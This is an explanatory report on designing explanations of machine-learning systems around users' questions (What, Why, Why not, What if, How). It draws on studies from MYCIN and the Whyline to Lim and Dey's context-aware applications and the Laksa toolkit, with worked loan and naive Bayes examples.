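# Designing Explanations of Machine-Learning Systems Around Users' Questions: What, Why, Why Not, How and What If

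## The questions people ask about a machine's decision

A machine-learning model is a program that a training procedure fits to past examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by hand. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to flag patients at risk. People who receive an output often want to know more than the output, and the field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for telling them. Their questions vary. A refused loan applicant may ask why, or what to change before trying again, and a true answer to one question can be useless for the other.

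Researchers sort explanations by the question they answer. Six question types cover most of what users ask about a system: What, Why, Why not, What if, How to be that, and How. Each can be defined fairly exactly in terms of a model f and an input x. The input is a list of features, which are the individual values the model uses, such as age or income, and f(x) is the model's output for that input.

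### Six questions about one loan

A hypothetical lender uses a small decision tree as its model. The tree approves anyone with savings of at least 20,000. For everyone else, it checks yearly income and then debt, and approves only if income is at least 30,000 and debt is below 10,000. One applicant has savings of 5,000, a yearly income of 28,000 and debt of 6,000.

| Question type | What it asks about f and x | Answer for this applicant |
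|---|---|---|
| What | The value of f(x) | Refused |
| Why | Which parts of x produced f(x) | Savings are under 20,000 and income is under 30,000 |
| Why not | Why f(x) is not some other, expected output | There are two routes to approval; low savings close the first and low income closes the second |
| What if | f(x′) for a changed input x′ | With no debt: refused. With an income of 31,000: approved |
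| How to be that | The smallest change to x that gives a chosen other output | An income higher by 2,000 |
| How | The general rule, for every x | Approve on savings of 20,000, or on an income of 30,000 with debt under 10,000 |

Debt is not part of the Why answer because the tree stops at the income test, before the debt test. A debt of 6,000 would have passed the debt test anyway, and the model still refuses an applicant with savings of 5,000, an income of 28,000 and no debt. But debt is part of the general rule, and it can lead the model to refuse other applicants, such as someone with the same savings, an income of 31,000 and a debt of 12,000. An applicant who received only the general rule, and who knows that lenders dislike debt, might well spend a year paying off the 6,000 without changing the decision.

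A local explanation covers one output, such as a refusal, while a global explanation covers how the model works in general. The How question is global, and the others are about a particular case.

Why and Why not questions have nearly the same answer when a model has only two possible outputs, but their answers differ once there is a third. Suppose the lender also sends borderline cases to a human officer. Answering "Why was my case not sent to an officer?" then requires explaining what counts as borderline, which the answer to the Why question doesn't include.

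Anyone can read all six answers off a tree this small. Models with thousands or millions of internal values allow no such reading, so developers turn to post-hoc explanation, which means computing an explanation after training for a model that people cannot read directly. Different questions then need different techniques. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, matched the main families of technique to question types:

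- Feature attribution, a score for how much each feature pushed one output up or down, mainly answers Why.
- A display of how the prediction moves as one feature moves answers What if.
- A search for a similar input with a different output answers How to be that.
- A small tree or a set of rules that approximates the whole model answers How.

An approximating tree could in principle also answer Why or What if for a single person, but Liao and colleagues warn that it may not cover every case. Where it fails, the explanation is not faithful, meaning that it does not describe what produced the output. They also add a seventh question, How to still be this, which asks how far an input can change before the output changes. The loan applicant's debt, for example, can rise without limit and the application will still be refused.

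### What counts as the smallest change

An answer to a "How to be that" question is usually a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) established the current form of the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of a bank that refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000 and would have offered it at £45,000. Such an explanation describes how the decision depends on external facts, not how the model works inside, so it suits models that nobody can read. Formally, the task is to find the input x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) from the actual input x, among all inputs for which f(x′) is the desired output. Recent technical work keeps the same basic definition. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025)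 defines a counterfactual as an input that differs minimally from the original but receives a different prediction, and it treats the number of altered features as a separate measure of quality.

The distance d is hard to choose. In the loan example, either 2,000 more income or 15,000 more savings would lead to approval. The income change is the smaller amount of money, but 2,000 a year isn't directly comparable to a one-time 15,000. A common fix is to divide each change by how much that feature varies among past applicants. If savings typically vary by 30,000 and incomes by 3,000, the savings change is half a typical spread and the income change is two thirds of one, so the savings change is now smaller. Counting altered features doesn't settle the choice either, since both suggestions alter only one.

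Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that the spread of the training data cannot by itself make features comparable, because applicants care about the effort and time a change takes. They also point out that people perform actions and do not set feature values. One action can change several features at once. If the applicant finds a job at 31,000 but has to borrow 5,000 for a car to get there, debt reaches 11,000 and the lender refuses again, although the applicant did what the explanation recommended. Conversely, the applicant could borrow 15,000 and put it in a savings account, and the tree would approve the application because its first test ignores debt, although the lender presumably did not intend this.

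Wachter and colleagues had seen part of this difficulty and suggested giving several counterfactuals, chosen by considering what the person can realistically change. That seems clearly right for the loan, since listing both options adds only one sentence.

Even a good counterfactual can omit reasons for a decision. The applicant's Why answer includes low savings and low income, but the How to be that answer includes only income. Reasons tell people what counted against them, while a counterfactual tells them how to get a different result next time, and Barocas and colleagues treat these as different aims. A person who receives only a counterfactual may never learn about other strong factors that counted against them. A lender that substitutes one kind of explanation for the other may not answer the question the applicant asked.

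### Where the questions come from

The question types are older than today's machine learning. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them, reasoned with if-then rules supplied by experts. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of that work, Edward Shortliffe had added a RULE command that printed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. The team then noticed that the same rule in English would partly justify to a doctor the question the program was asking. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added another command, HOW.

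Scott, Clancey and colleagues illustrate the WHY and HOW commands in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints the rule it is trying to apply. Three laboratory facts about the organism are already established, so if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY moves one step up, to the goal of identifying the organism. HOW gives the grounds for something already established. For one of the laboratory facts, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question where the doctor entered it.

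MYCIN's WHY meant "why do you need to know this?", and its HOW meant "how did you establish that?", which would fall under Why in the six-way scheme. The meaning of "how" has continued to vary since. Liao and colleagues use How for the overall logic of a model, whereas 2009 experiments with software that senses its user's situation use How To for questions about getting a given result. Readers therefore have to check what each paper means by the word. In this report, How always means the general rule, and How to be that means the way to a different result.

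MYCIN also answered other types of questions, which doctors typed in ordinary English. To answer a Why not question, such as why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program looked up what had stopped the rules that would have reached the missing conclusion. For a general How question, such as how it decides that an organism might be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, it gave the kinds of evidence that most of the relevant rules share.

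The program could give these answers because its rules were readable and because it kept a record, called the history tree, of every goal it had pursued and every rule that had succeeded or failed. But the answers had problems that are still familiar. The rules didn't include the medical reasons behind them, so a printed rule showed that a conclusion followed but not why, which was a serious gap for students. The team also found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before.

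What questions became important with context-aware applications, which sense a user's situation and act on it without being told. A refused applicant knows about the refusal, but someone in a building full of sensors may not know that a system has inferred anything. In *Intelligibility and Accountability*, Bellotti and Edwards (2001) recall a research system that logged people's activities, often guessed them wrongly and gave no feedback. One of the two learned that it had already been tracking her only when she volunteered to use it. They argued for intelligibility, meaning that such systems must be able to show users "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about it". The first and last of these are What questions, and the middle one is close to Why. Bellotti and Edwards also asked for "feedforward", an answer to "What will happen if I do this?", which is a What if question.

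Their everyday example is a thermostat that displays its target temperature. A person in a hot room who sees a reasonable setting can work out that the air conditioner has broken. Without the display, the thermostat would work just as well, but nobody could tell a fault from a bad setting.

Neither MYCIN's designers nor Bellotti and Edwards measured, in these works, how useful an answer to Why is to the person asking. The Whyline, a debugging tool, came closer. Programmers pick a question such as "Why didn't Pac resize?" from a menu, and the tool traces the events in the running program that explain the behaviour. (In that case Pac, the player's character in a Pac-Man game, had already eaten the big dot, and the programmer's own code blocked the shrinking.) *Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) also reports an earlier study of novices and experts working in Alice, a system for building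 animated 3D worlds. Of the questions these programmers asked when something went wrong, 68% were why-didn't questions. Half of all their errors came from false assumptions they had made while debugging an existing error.

With the tool, programmers resolved six matched debugging problems 7.8 times faster on average. They also finished an average of 3.20 of six tasks in 90 minutes, compared with 2.25 without it. These differences are large, but only four programmers worked without the tool and five with it, in two separate studies, and the designers kept improving the tool between sessions.

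The follow-up study, *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009), was stronger. Twenty master's students in software engineering looked for the causes of two real bugs in a program of 150,000 lines. Half used the Whyline and half used a conventional debugger in the same interface. All ten Whyline users found the cause of the first bug, compared with three of the others, and they took about half the time. Four Whyline users and none of the others found the cause of the second, harder bug. The gap might be narrower in ordinary work, because the students did not know the program and could not edit the code, which is a common way to find bugs. Still, the study is good evidence that direct answers to Why questions can save people from guessing.

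The students in that experiment hardly ever asked why-didn't questions, although these had made up two thirds of the questions in the earlier observations. Ko and Myers couldn't tell whether the slow answers (some took up to a minute) put students off, whether students overlooked the option, or whether the tasks didn't call for it. Counts of which questions people ask therefore depend on the tool and the task as well as on the people. The Whyline also often led students to the faulty code without helping them see what was wrong with it, because it had no information about what the program was supposed to do. MYCIN's printed rules had much the same gap.

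### The comparison inside a why-question

Why and Why not may be similar questions. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened instead of something else. The full question is "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is the alternative (the foil), which is often unstated. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the listener expected the door to stay shut, but not if the listener wondered why she didn't switch on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action.

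A contrast also makes the answer shorter. Mentioning the six legs is enough to explain why a program labelled a picture a beetle rather than a spider. Without the contrast, the explanation would have to list everything that makes something a beetle.

Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that every why-question has a foil. They hold that some why-questions simply ask for the causal story, typically out of curiosity, and that contrastive questions come from surprise. The dispute matters less for design, because people who query a machine's decision have often just been surprised, so there is usually a foil. The difficulty is identifying it. Software that assumes the bare opposite ("rather than not P") ends up having to list every cause again. Miller suggests asking the user or inferring the foil, perhaps from what would have been normal in the situation.

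The refused applicant could have several foils in mind, such as approval, a smaller loan, or the approval of a neighbour with similar savings. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) separates the last kind from the others. In "Why P rather than Q?", the foil is an output that the person expected but that did not occur. In "Why P but Q?", both outputs occurred, in different cases or at different times. Answering the question about the neighbour requires comparing two inputs, say an income of 30,500 against 28,000, so an explanation built from the applicant's data alone cannot answer it.

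### Judging what happened, and getting something to happen

The six questions also differ in what people do with the answers. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gaps between a person and a machine, now usually known as Norman's gulfs. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between the state of the system and the person's understanding of it, where the person asks what the system did and whether that was what they wanted. A display that conveys a good picture of how the system works narrows this gulf. The gulf of execution is the gap between what the person wants and what the system needs in order to do it. Controls that match how the person thinks about the task narrow this gulf.

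What, Why and Why not serve evaluation because they help someone judge whether an existing output was right. What if and How to be that serve execution because they are about an output the person wants to bring about. How serves both in principle, but users have to apply the rule themselves and can get it wrong, as the applicant who pays off a harmless debt does. The thermostat covers both gulfs with two simple parts, a readout and a dial. A refusal letter that gives only reasons covers evaluation but leaves the applicant to guess how to get a different decision.

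### What a design team has to decide

In a transparency design process, a team decides what to explain to users and how to show it, then tests the result. Liao and colleagues describe one such process, by Eiband and colleagues, in which the team decides what to explain before deciding how to explain it. This means choosing the explanation's content, audience, timing and form.

The content of an explanation depends on which question types it answers, and that choice depends largely on the audience. The loan applicant mostly needs Why and How to be that. The bank's auditor, who has to defend the model as a whole, needs How. Timing matters too. A What if calculator is most useful before anyone applies, and a Why answer belongs with the refusal. MYCIN offered WHY when it asked the doctor for information. For Bellotti and Edwards, what the system should do at a given moment depends on how much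 doubt there is about what the user wants. When there is almost none, the system should act and make correction easy; when there is more, it should ask for confirmation first; and when there is no real basis for a guess, it should offer a choice. Form can decide whether an explanation works at all. MYCIN's first RULE command showed this, because a doctor could use a rule written in English but not the same rule in LISP.

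The people who pay for the system also have an interest in how much it explains. Anyone with unrestricted use of a What if calculator could find the lender's 30,000 income threshold in a few tries, and Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist explanations that eventually reveal the model.

Designers have to do most of this early. Scott and colleagues make choosing the question types their first design step, because that choice determines what the explanation software must do and what the main program must store for it. MYCIN could answer a question about a rejected diagnosis only because its history tree kept failed rules as well as successful ones. Bellotti and Edwards make a similar complaint about sensing software that is split into separate components. If the user-facing component receives only a conclusion, such as "these people are in a meeting", it cannot explain how the system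 reached that conclusion.

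## Context-aware applications in 2009: which answers taught users and which they asked for

In 2009 Brian Lim and Anind Dey published two studies of explanations in context-aware applications. The first, with Daniel Avrahami, measured how well people understood a system after receiving one kind of answer, and the second measured what people wanted to know. Answers to Why questions did well in both. Answers to What if questions taught people no more than bare examples did, and hardly anyone asked for them, but people rated them fairly highly once someone had suggested the question.

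### Learning a small system from 24 examples

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, taught people how a small decision tree worked and then tested them on it. The tree turned a few input values into one of two outputs. Each participant studied 24 examples of inputs with the resulting output. One group saw only the examples. Each of the other groups also received one kind of explanation: Why, Why Not, What If, or How To (the study's name for "How to be that"). Participants then had to fill in missing values in new cases and say in their own words how the system reached its outputs, without further explanations.

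The first experiment had 53 participants and the second had 158. In the second, people who had received Why answers got 80.0% of the test right, compared with 74.2% for Why Not and 61.7% for no explanation. People who had received What If answers did no better than those who had received no explanation. Those who had received How To answers were slightly more likely to grasp what type of rule the system followed, such as a comparison with a cut-off value, but did no better otherwise.

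A gain of 18 percentage points is large for a short text beside each example, since the group without explanations saw the same 24 examples. The order of Why and Why Not is less certain, because each group had only about thirty people and their scores differed by six points. Participants' written answers support the same order, though, since people given Why Not explanations did adequately on the test but understood the system less well.

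People who received Why answers also trusted the system more, while What If and How To answers did little to raise trust. It is unclear how good this effect is, because participants learned what the system did but not whether they should trust it, and a Why answer that raised trust in a bad system would do harm.

The lower result for Why Not may be due to a negation that the reader has to undo, even though the Why and Why Not answers are logically equivalent in a system with only two outputs. For example, an imaginary wristband reports exercise when heart rate is above 120 and pace is above 5 km/h, and reports rest otherwise. Its wearer has a heart rate of 130 and a pace of 7 km/h. The Why answer is that both values are above their limits. The answer to "Why not rest?" is that rest needs a heart rate of 120 or less, or a pace of 5 km/h or less, and neither condition holds. To work out the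 rule for exercise from the second answer, the wearer has to turn "not (A or B)" into "not A and not B". People who skip this step don't learn what exercise requires, only what ruled out rest.

The What If group had a different disadvantage: a What If answer gives the output for some input, and each of the 24 examples already did that, so the group mostly got more examples of the same kind. What If answers become more useful when people can choose the inputs. Someone looking for the wristband's heart-rate limit could try 100, then 140, then 120, and narrow it down in a few attempts, but a fixed set of examples leaves little room for this. The test may also have favoured the other answers, because people mostly had to explain outputs, whereas What If is more useful for producing a desired output (Norman's gulf of execution). A fairer test would give people a result to reach and count how many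 attempts they needed.

Later accounts sometimes omit the poor results for What If explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) cites the experiment as evidence that all four kinds of explanation improved performance over no explanation. That is wrong for What If, and for How To it holds only for the type of rule. A team that relied on this summary could build a What If panel based on a result the experiment did not produce.

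### Later tests, with two outputs and with seven

Later experiments on AI decisions also teach people first and test them afterwards, but they compare different explanations. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared two wordings of the same reason. Some participants learned about an app that decided whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving. One group read "because" sentences, such as that Elliot was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach. Another read counterfactuals, such as that Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Two more groups did the same for an unfamiliar subject, an app that decided whether chemicals were safe to handle. Everyone saw 16 cases with explanations, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then predicted the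 app's decision in 16 new cases.

The 177 participants in this first experiment found the counterfactuals more helpful, but their predictions were no more accurate than those of people who had read "because" sentences. A designer who chose explanations by asking users which they liked would have picked the counterfactuals without improving anyone's predictions. In a second experiment, participants made their own decisions about the cases instead of predicting the app's, and counterfactuals did improve accuracy more. Celar and Byrne's theory is that a "because" sentence at first brings to mind only what happened, while a counterfactual also brings to mind what would have happened otherwise, which adds information but takes more effort. None of these experiments had a group without explanations, so they cannot show how much either wording taught.

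In two further experiments, the app's decisions and explanations were wrong. Participants had been more accurate about alcohol than about chemicals when the app was right, but now they were less accurate about alcohol, presumably because the app contradicted what they already knew about drinking. How much people learn from an explanation depends partly on what they already believed, though a test on one small system can't show how strongly.

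The order of Why and Why not found in 2009 may not hold for systems with more than two outputs. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters with different goals, abilities and preferences. Most participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with advice from a simulated AI that was right 71.4% of the time, then five more alone. A control group did all of them without AI. Some participants received a plain Why answer, which gave the points in favour of the AI's choice, while others received an answer to "Why this exercise rather than that one?"

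To find the foil, the alternative in such a question, Buçinca and colleagues tried both of Miller's suggestions, asking people for it and inferring it. For the inferred foil they fitted two scoring models of the same form:

score = w · g(x, y)

Here g(x, y) is a list of how well exercise y suits character x in intensity, goals and preferences, and w is a list of how much each entry counts. One set of weights, wₑ, came from an expert's choices, and another came from the choices of laypeople. The foil is the exercise that scores highest with the laypeople's weights, leaving out the exercise that the AI recommends (the fact). The explanation then covers only the entries where the following difference is not zero, with ∘ meaning that the lists are multiplied entry by entry:

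wₑ ∘ g(x, fact) − wₑ ∘ g(x, foil)

A positive entry favours the AI's choice and a negative one favours the foil. Suppose the character wants to lose weight, the AI recommends running, and most people would pick pilates. If the two exercises differ only in their value as cardio, the explanation mentions only cardio. A language model then puts this into ordinary sentences and adds the missing common knowledge, such as the fact that cardio helps with weight loss.

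The analysis covered 628 people. The table gives the share of correct answers in the last five tasks, adjusted for performance in the first five.

| Help during the 14 middle tasks | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| AI's choice with a plain Why answer | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 43% |
| Contrast with a predicted human choice | 47% |

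Participants learned significantly more from a contrast with a predicted choice than from the plain Why answer, which was not significantly better than practice without AI. Those who had to choose first, and then saw an explanation of the difference from their own choice, learned about as much as those whose choice was predicted, but felt less competent and less autonomous. A contrast with a random alternative did somewhat worse than one with a predicted choice, though the difference was only marginally significant, so part of the benefit may come from seeing any comparison.

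These results are compatible with the 2009 experiment because Lim and colleagues tested whether people understood the system, while Buçinca and colleagues tested whether people got better at the task, which they could do without understanding the AI. Still, the newer result is a good reason not to assume that Why explanations work better than Why not explanations in a system with many possible outputs.

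### What people ask, and what they want once someone asks them

In *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, Lim and Dey (2009) showed 250 people scenarios from four applications and asked open questions about what they would want to know. *Why* came up 19.0% of the time, *How* 13.4%, *Why not* 8.2% and *What if* 0.5%. In a second experiment, Lim and Dey gave 610 people the questions to rate, and *What if* scored 5.15 out of 7.

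A team relying only on the first result would leave out What if, but the second result would probably lead it to include the question. The results likely differ because the researchers supplied the question in the second experiment. An application's odd behavior prompts people to ask why, but to ask what if, they first have to imagine a different situation, unless a researcher suggests the question.

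Open questions therefore probably understate the demand for What if. Ratings probably overstate it, because participants can say they would welcome more information without having to stop and read it during a busy day. It seems sensible to use the open answers to decide what an application should show by default, and the ratings to decide what it should offer on request. The What if button should then spell out the question, because few users will think of it themselves.

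People also wanted more explanation when an application behaved inappropriately, which fits the idea that surprise prompts why-questions, and in critical situations, where a mistake would have serious consequences. Lim and Dey recommend offering Why explanations in every context-aware application and choosing the other types to suit the circumstances. Their paper's table of sample answers appears to have the How and Why Not answers swapped.

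People who received Why answers became less satisfied with the application, which complicates the recommendation to offer Why everywhere. In the learning experiment, Why answers had raised trust. The scenarios may explain the difference, since some of them showed an application behaving badly, and a true Why answer then confirms that the application made a mistake or relied on a crude rule. A later experiment by Lim and Dey, with a location-aware and a sound-aware application, is consistent with this. Explanations helped when the application was certain, but did harm when it behaved appropriately and displayed low certainty. A team that measures only satisfaction could therefore remove an explanation because it accurately revealed a fault in the application.

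### Counting questions again, for a chatbot and for robots

Lim and Dey's participants read about applications but could not question them. For *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?* (2020), Kuźba and Biecek built a chatbot that answered questions about a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The model predicted a passenger's chance of surviving the Titanic. Users described a passenger, often themselves, and could then type any question, even one the chatbot could not answer. Over two weeks, Kuźba and Biecek collected 621 conversations of at least three queries each. People asked a Why question in 73 of them, a What if question in 72, and a How to be that question, about how to improve their chances, in 24.

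What if questions were about as common as Why questions, although almost nobody had asked them in 2009. The setting explains at least some of this difference. Changing a passenger's age or ticket class takes a few seconds, and the chatbot had a chart for answering such questions. Most users also came from the data-science community, where trying out inputs is routine, and some may have seen a demonstration beforehand. The count may be too low, because some users compared passengers by entering new details and asking for another prediction, which serves the same purpose as a What if question.

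Only one of the 621 conversations contained what Kuźba and Biecek call a contrastive question, which asks why two passengers receive different predictions, as when the refused loan applicant asks about a neighbour. Users may still have been interested in Why not. The only possible outcomes were survival and death, so "why is my chance so low?" is close to a Why not question, but Kuźba and Biecek counted it under Why.

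The chatbot also shows that suggesting a question can prompt users to ask it. The only query it suggested through a button, "what do you know about me", was the third most common and appeared in 57 conversations.

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, used a method closer to the 2009 one. They showed 100 people a selection from 22 short videos and written reports of robots doing housework. For each one, participants wrote two questions about what they had just seen and two about what such a robot should be able to answer more generally. This produced 1,893 usable questions. The largest category, at 21.4%, was questions about the details of what the robot had done, such as which ingredients it put in a salad. Why questions made up 9.8%, and 28% of those named an alternative, which makes them Why not questions. Participants asked 77 What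 if questions, such as what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing.

The three counts in the table are only roughly comparable, because the chatbot figures are shares of conversations and the robot figures are shares of questions.

| Question type | Scenarios of four applications, 2009 | Titanic chatbot, 2020 | Household robots, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 19.0% | 11.8% | about 7% |
| Why not | 8.2% | not counted separately | about 3% |
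| What if | 0.5% | 11.6% | about 4% |

Wachowiak and colleagues' participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each of their questions. Questions about potential problems, most of them What if questions, rated highest, averaging 4.01 out of 5. Why questions averaged 3.58, the second-lowest of twelve categories. What if questions were again uncommon but valued, although the ratings are not fully comparable with those from 2009 because participants rated only questions they had thought of themselves. The gap was also modest, and no category averaged below 3.5, so even the lowest-ranked questions seemed fairly important to the people who asked them.

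The low rating for Why may be partly because few of the scenarios showed a robot failing. The form of a scenario clearly changed what people asked. Written reports drew questions about the details of the task 36% of the time and videos only 16%, because a video already shows most of those details. Novices asked more about what had happened and what state the house was in, while people with more experience of robots asked more about potential problems. What if is also attractive for household robots because the owner has to decide whether to leave the robot unsupervised around breakable things.

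These counts suggest that a team should collect questions from its own users, showing them the system in the form they will use, and then ask them about the questions they did not raise. None of the counts gives a ranking that a team could copy.

### From circumstances to answers: the UbiGreen example

Lim and Dey turned their findings into a design procedure that goes from an application's circumstances to the types of question they raise, and then to the answers. They apply it to UbiGreen, a phone application meant to encourage people to drive alone less often. Froehlich, Dillahunt and colleagues (2009) describe in *UbiGreen* how the application worked and how people reacted to it, so what a designer using the procedure would expect can be compared with what users said.

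UbiGreen's display was the phone's wallpaper. In one version, a nearly bare tree gained leaves, then blossoms and finally apples as the phone's owner made green trips during the week. In the other, a polar bear's iceberg grew. Walking, cycling, carpooling and public transport all counted equally. A sensor worn at the waist recognised walking, running and cycling. For vehicles, the phone inferred movement from changes in the mobile-phone masts within range, then prompted the owner to specify the kind of vehicle. Automatically sensed trips of six minutes or less earned nothing, a rule meant to screen out false detections. Users could also report missed trips.

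A designer who starts from the circumstances would see that the application is not critical, since the worst direct result of an error is a missing leaf. But errors are likely, because the application has to infer trips from indirect signals, and people know whether they have just walked to work. This suggests that the important questions are What (what has the application registered?) and Why not (why didn't this trip count?).

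The UbiGreen field study supports this. Thirteen people used the application for about three weeks on average, and in the first week some were disappointed when it missed their trips. One said, "I felt like I was being cheated out of my points". Under pressure in the middle of the study, Froehlich and colleagues quickly added a screen showing which activity the application was currently sensing and whether the sensor and the network connection were working. This is a What answer, and users could work out some Why not answers from it, such as a lost connection to the sensor. A team that had asked beforehand when its application was likely to fail could have had the screen ready on the first day.

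The screen did not cover every case. The following answers are invented, but each uses only rules and signals that UbiGreen had:

- **What?** The sensor is connected and has registered cycling.
- **Why did the tree grow?** The sensor registered a walk of eleven minutes.
- **Why did it not grow?** The walk lasted five minutes, and automatically sensed trips must last more than six.
- **How does the tree grow?** Each green trip that counts moves the picture forward, whatever the means of transport.
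- **What if I take the bus tomorrow?** The phone will ask about the trip afterwards, and the tree will grow once you confirm that it was a bus.

To give the Why not answer, UbiGreen would have to keep a record of walks that were too short to count, as MYCIN kept its failed rules. Lim and Dey later built a toolkit that generates such answers for developers. Sometimes the answer is that the trip will count in a moment. UbiGreen took a while to notice that a vehicle journey had ended, and one user got tired of waiting and reported bus trips by hand. Across all users, people started the report themselves for 41% of the recorded trips. A message that the phone was still checking whether the journey had finished might have saved them some of that work.

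The How question needs more care in this application than the others do. Many participants treated UbiGreen as a game, and one worried that it would encourage people to make unnecessary trips for points. A complete How answer would make this easier, since it tells users that a seven-minute walk around the block earns as many points as cycling to work. The designers could keep the rule vague or change the rewards. Froehlich and colleagues suggest giving more points for walking and cycling, and rewarding users for making fewer trips than the week before. Users who learned these rules and played to them would mostly be doing what the designers wanted.

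## Laksa: a phone application that answered its users' questions

A developer who wanted UbiGreen to give answers like these would have had to program each one by hand. Lim and Dey's Intelligibility Toolkit, a software library from 2010, generates them from the model that makes the application's decisions. *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011) describes Laksa, a phone application that uses the toolkit and tells friends and colleagues whether its owner is free to talk. Lim and Dey watched twelve people question Laksa, often about its mistakes. Laksa could usually give the explanation people needed, but they often asked for a less useful one or misread the one they got.

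The toolkit covers eight question types. Five also appeared in the 2009 studies: What, Why, Why Not, What If and How To. The other three are Inputs (which values affect this output?), Outputs (what else could it have been?) and Certainty (how certain is this output?). In the toolkit, How To means "when would the output be Y?", and the answer lists every condition for Y, including those that already hold, so users still have to work out what would need to change.

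Four components produce an answer. The Querier takes the user's question, the Explainer derives the answer from the model, the Reducer shortens it, and the Presenter turns it into text or a picture. The Explainer has to suit the model, so the toolkit has Explainers for hand-written rules, decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and hidden Markov models.

### Answers from rules and trees

For a set of rules, the Explainer writes the conditions for each output as a list of alternatives, each of which joins several conditions with "and". Suppose an invented phone application marks its owner as unavailable under this rule:

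(place is office AND sound is talking) OR (place is library AND ringer is silent)

The Explainer answers How To with the whole rule. For Why, it gives only the alternatives whose conditions all hold, so an owner who is talking in the office gets the first one. For Why Not, it lists the conditions that fail in each alternative for the output the user expected. If the owner is in a quiet library with the ringer on, the application reports that the owner is available. If the user then asks "Why not unavailable?", the Explainer answers that the place and sound conditions both fail in the first alternative, and only the ringer condition fails in the second.

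A decision tree has the same form. Each route from the top to an output is one alternative, and the tests along the route are its conditions. The lender's tree, for example, has two routes to approval.

The Reducer can make a How To answer wrong by dropping one condition from inside an alternative. For example, "you are unavailable when you are in the office" omits the condition about talking. If the Reducer drops a whole alternative instead, the rest is still a correct way to get the output. A Why Not answer is easier to shorten, because a single failed condition is enough to rule out an alternative, but someone who fixes that condition may find that a second one also fails.

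Rules can also trigger each other, in which case the answer to a Why question is a chain of rules. *PervasiveCrystal* (Vermeulen, Vanderhulst and colleagues, 2010) describes a museum where a visitor waves at a screen, a film starts and the lights go out. One rule starts the film when a camera detects motion, and another turns off the lights whenever a film is playing. To explain why the lights went out, the software traces the event back through both rules. Why Not questions are harder because an event that never happened leaves no trace. The software has to check every rule that could have caused the event for a false condition or a missing trigger.

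PervasiveCrystal also puts a button beside each answer. After a Why answer the visitor can undo the action, and after a Why Not answer the visitor can make it happen anyway. All five people in a pilot study found the causes of the events they were asked about, although four of them had programming experience.

### Adding up the evidence in a naive Bayes classifier

A naive Bayes classifier has no conditions to list. It starts from how common each output is, then multiplies by how often each observed feature value occurs with that output. It is "naive" because it treats the features as independent of each other once the output is known. For an output y and feature values x₁ to xₙ:

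P(y | x) ∝ P(y) × P(x₁ | y) × … × P(xₙ | y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives each output a score:

s(y) = ln P(y) + ln P(x₁ | y) + … + ln P(xₙ | y)

The classifier chooses the output with the highest score. The score means little by itself, so an explanation has to compare it with something. One way to answer Why is to subtract the average score of all the other outputs. Each feature then contributes its own difference, which is positive if the feature favours y and negative if it counts against y. If there are only two outputs, y and z, the average covers only z, and the evidence for y is:

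s(y) − s(z) = ln [P(y) / P(z)] + ln [P(x₁ | y) / P(x₁ | z)] + … + ln [P(xₙ | y) / P(xₙ | z)]

This sum is the log-odds of y, the logarithm of how many times more probable y is than z.

Suppose a phone must classify a sound as talking or music. In its training examples, 40% of the sounds were talking and 60% were music. The phone detects frequent pauses, which occur in half of talking but only a tenth of music. The starting shares contribute ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and the pauses contribute ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. The total is 1.20, which corresponds to odds of 3.3 to 1 in favour of talking, or a certainty of 77%. A bar chart would show a short bar against talking and a longer one for it.

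If the sound also has a steady pitch, which occurs in 20% of talking and 40% of music, that feature contributes ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69. The total falls to 0.51, or odds of 1.7 to 1 in favor of talking. The phone still reports talking, but the user can see that the steady pitch is evidence for music.

To answer Why Not, the Explainer subtracts the score of the alternative that the user named. With three possible outputs, "Why not music?" and "Why not background noise?" get different charts, and the difference can be large. Suppose talking scores −3.2, music −3.3 and noise −9.0. Talking is 2.95 ahead of the average of the other two, so a user who asks Why would see a clear win. But talking is only 0.1 ahead of music, so a user who asks "Why not music?" would see that the two were nearly tied.

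This approach also works for hidden Markov models, which infer a sequence of activities from a sequence of sensor readings. The log-probability of a sequence is again a sum, with one term for each reading and one for each step from one activity to the next.

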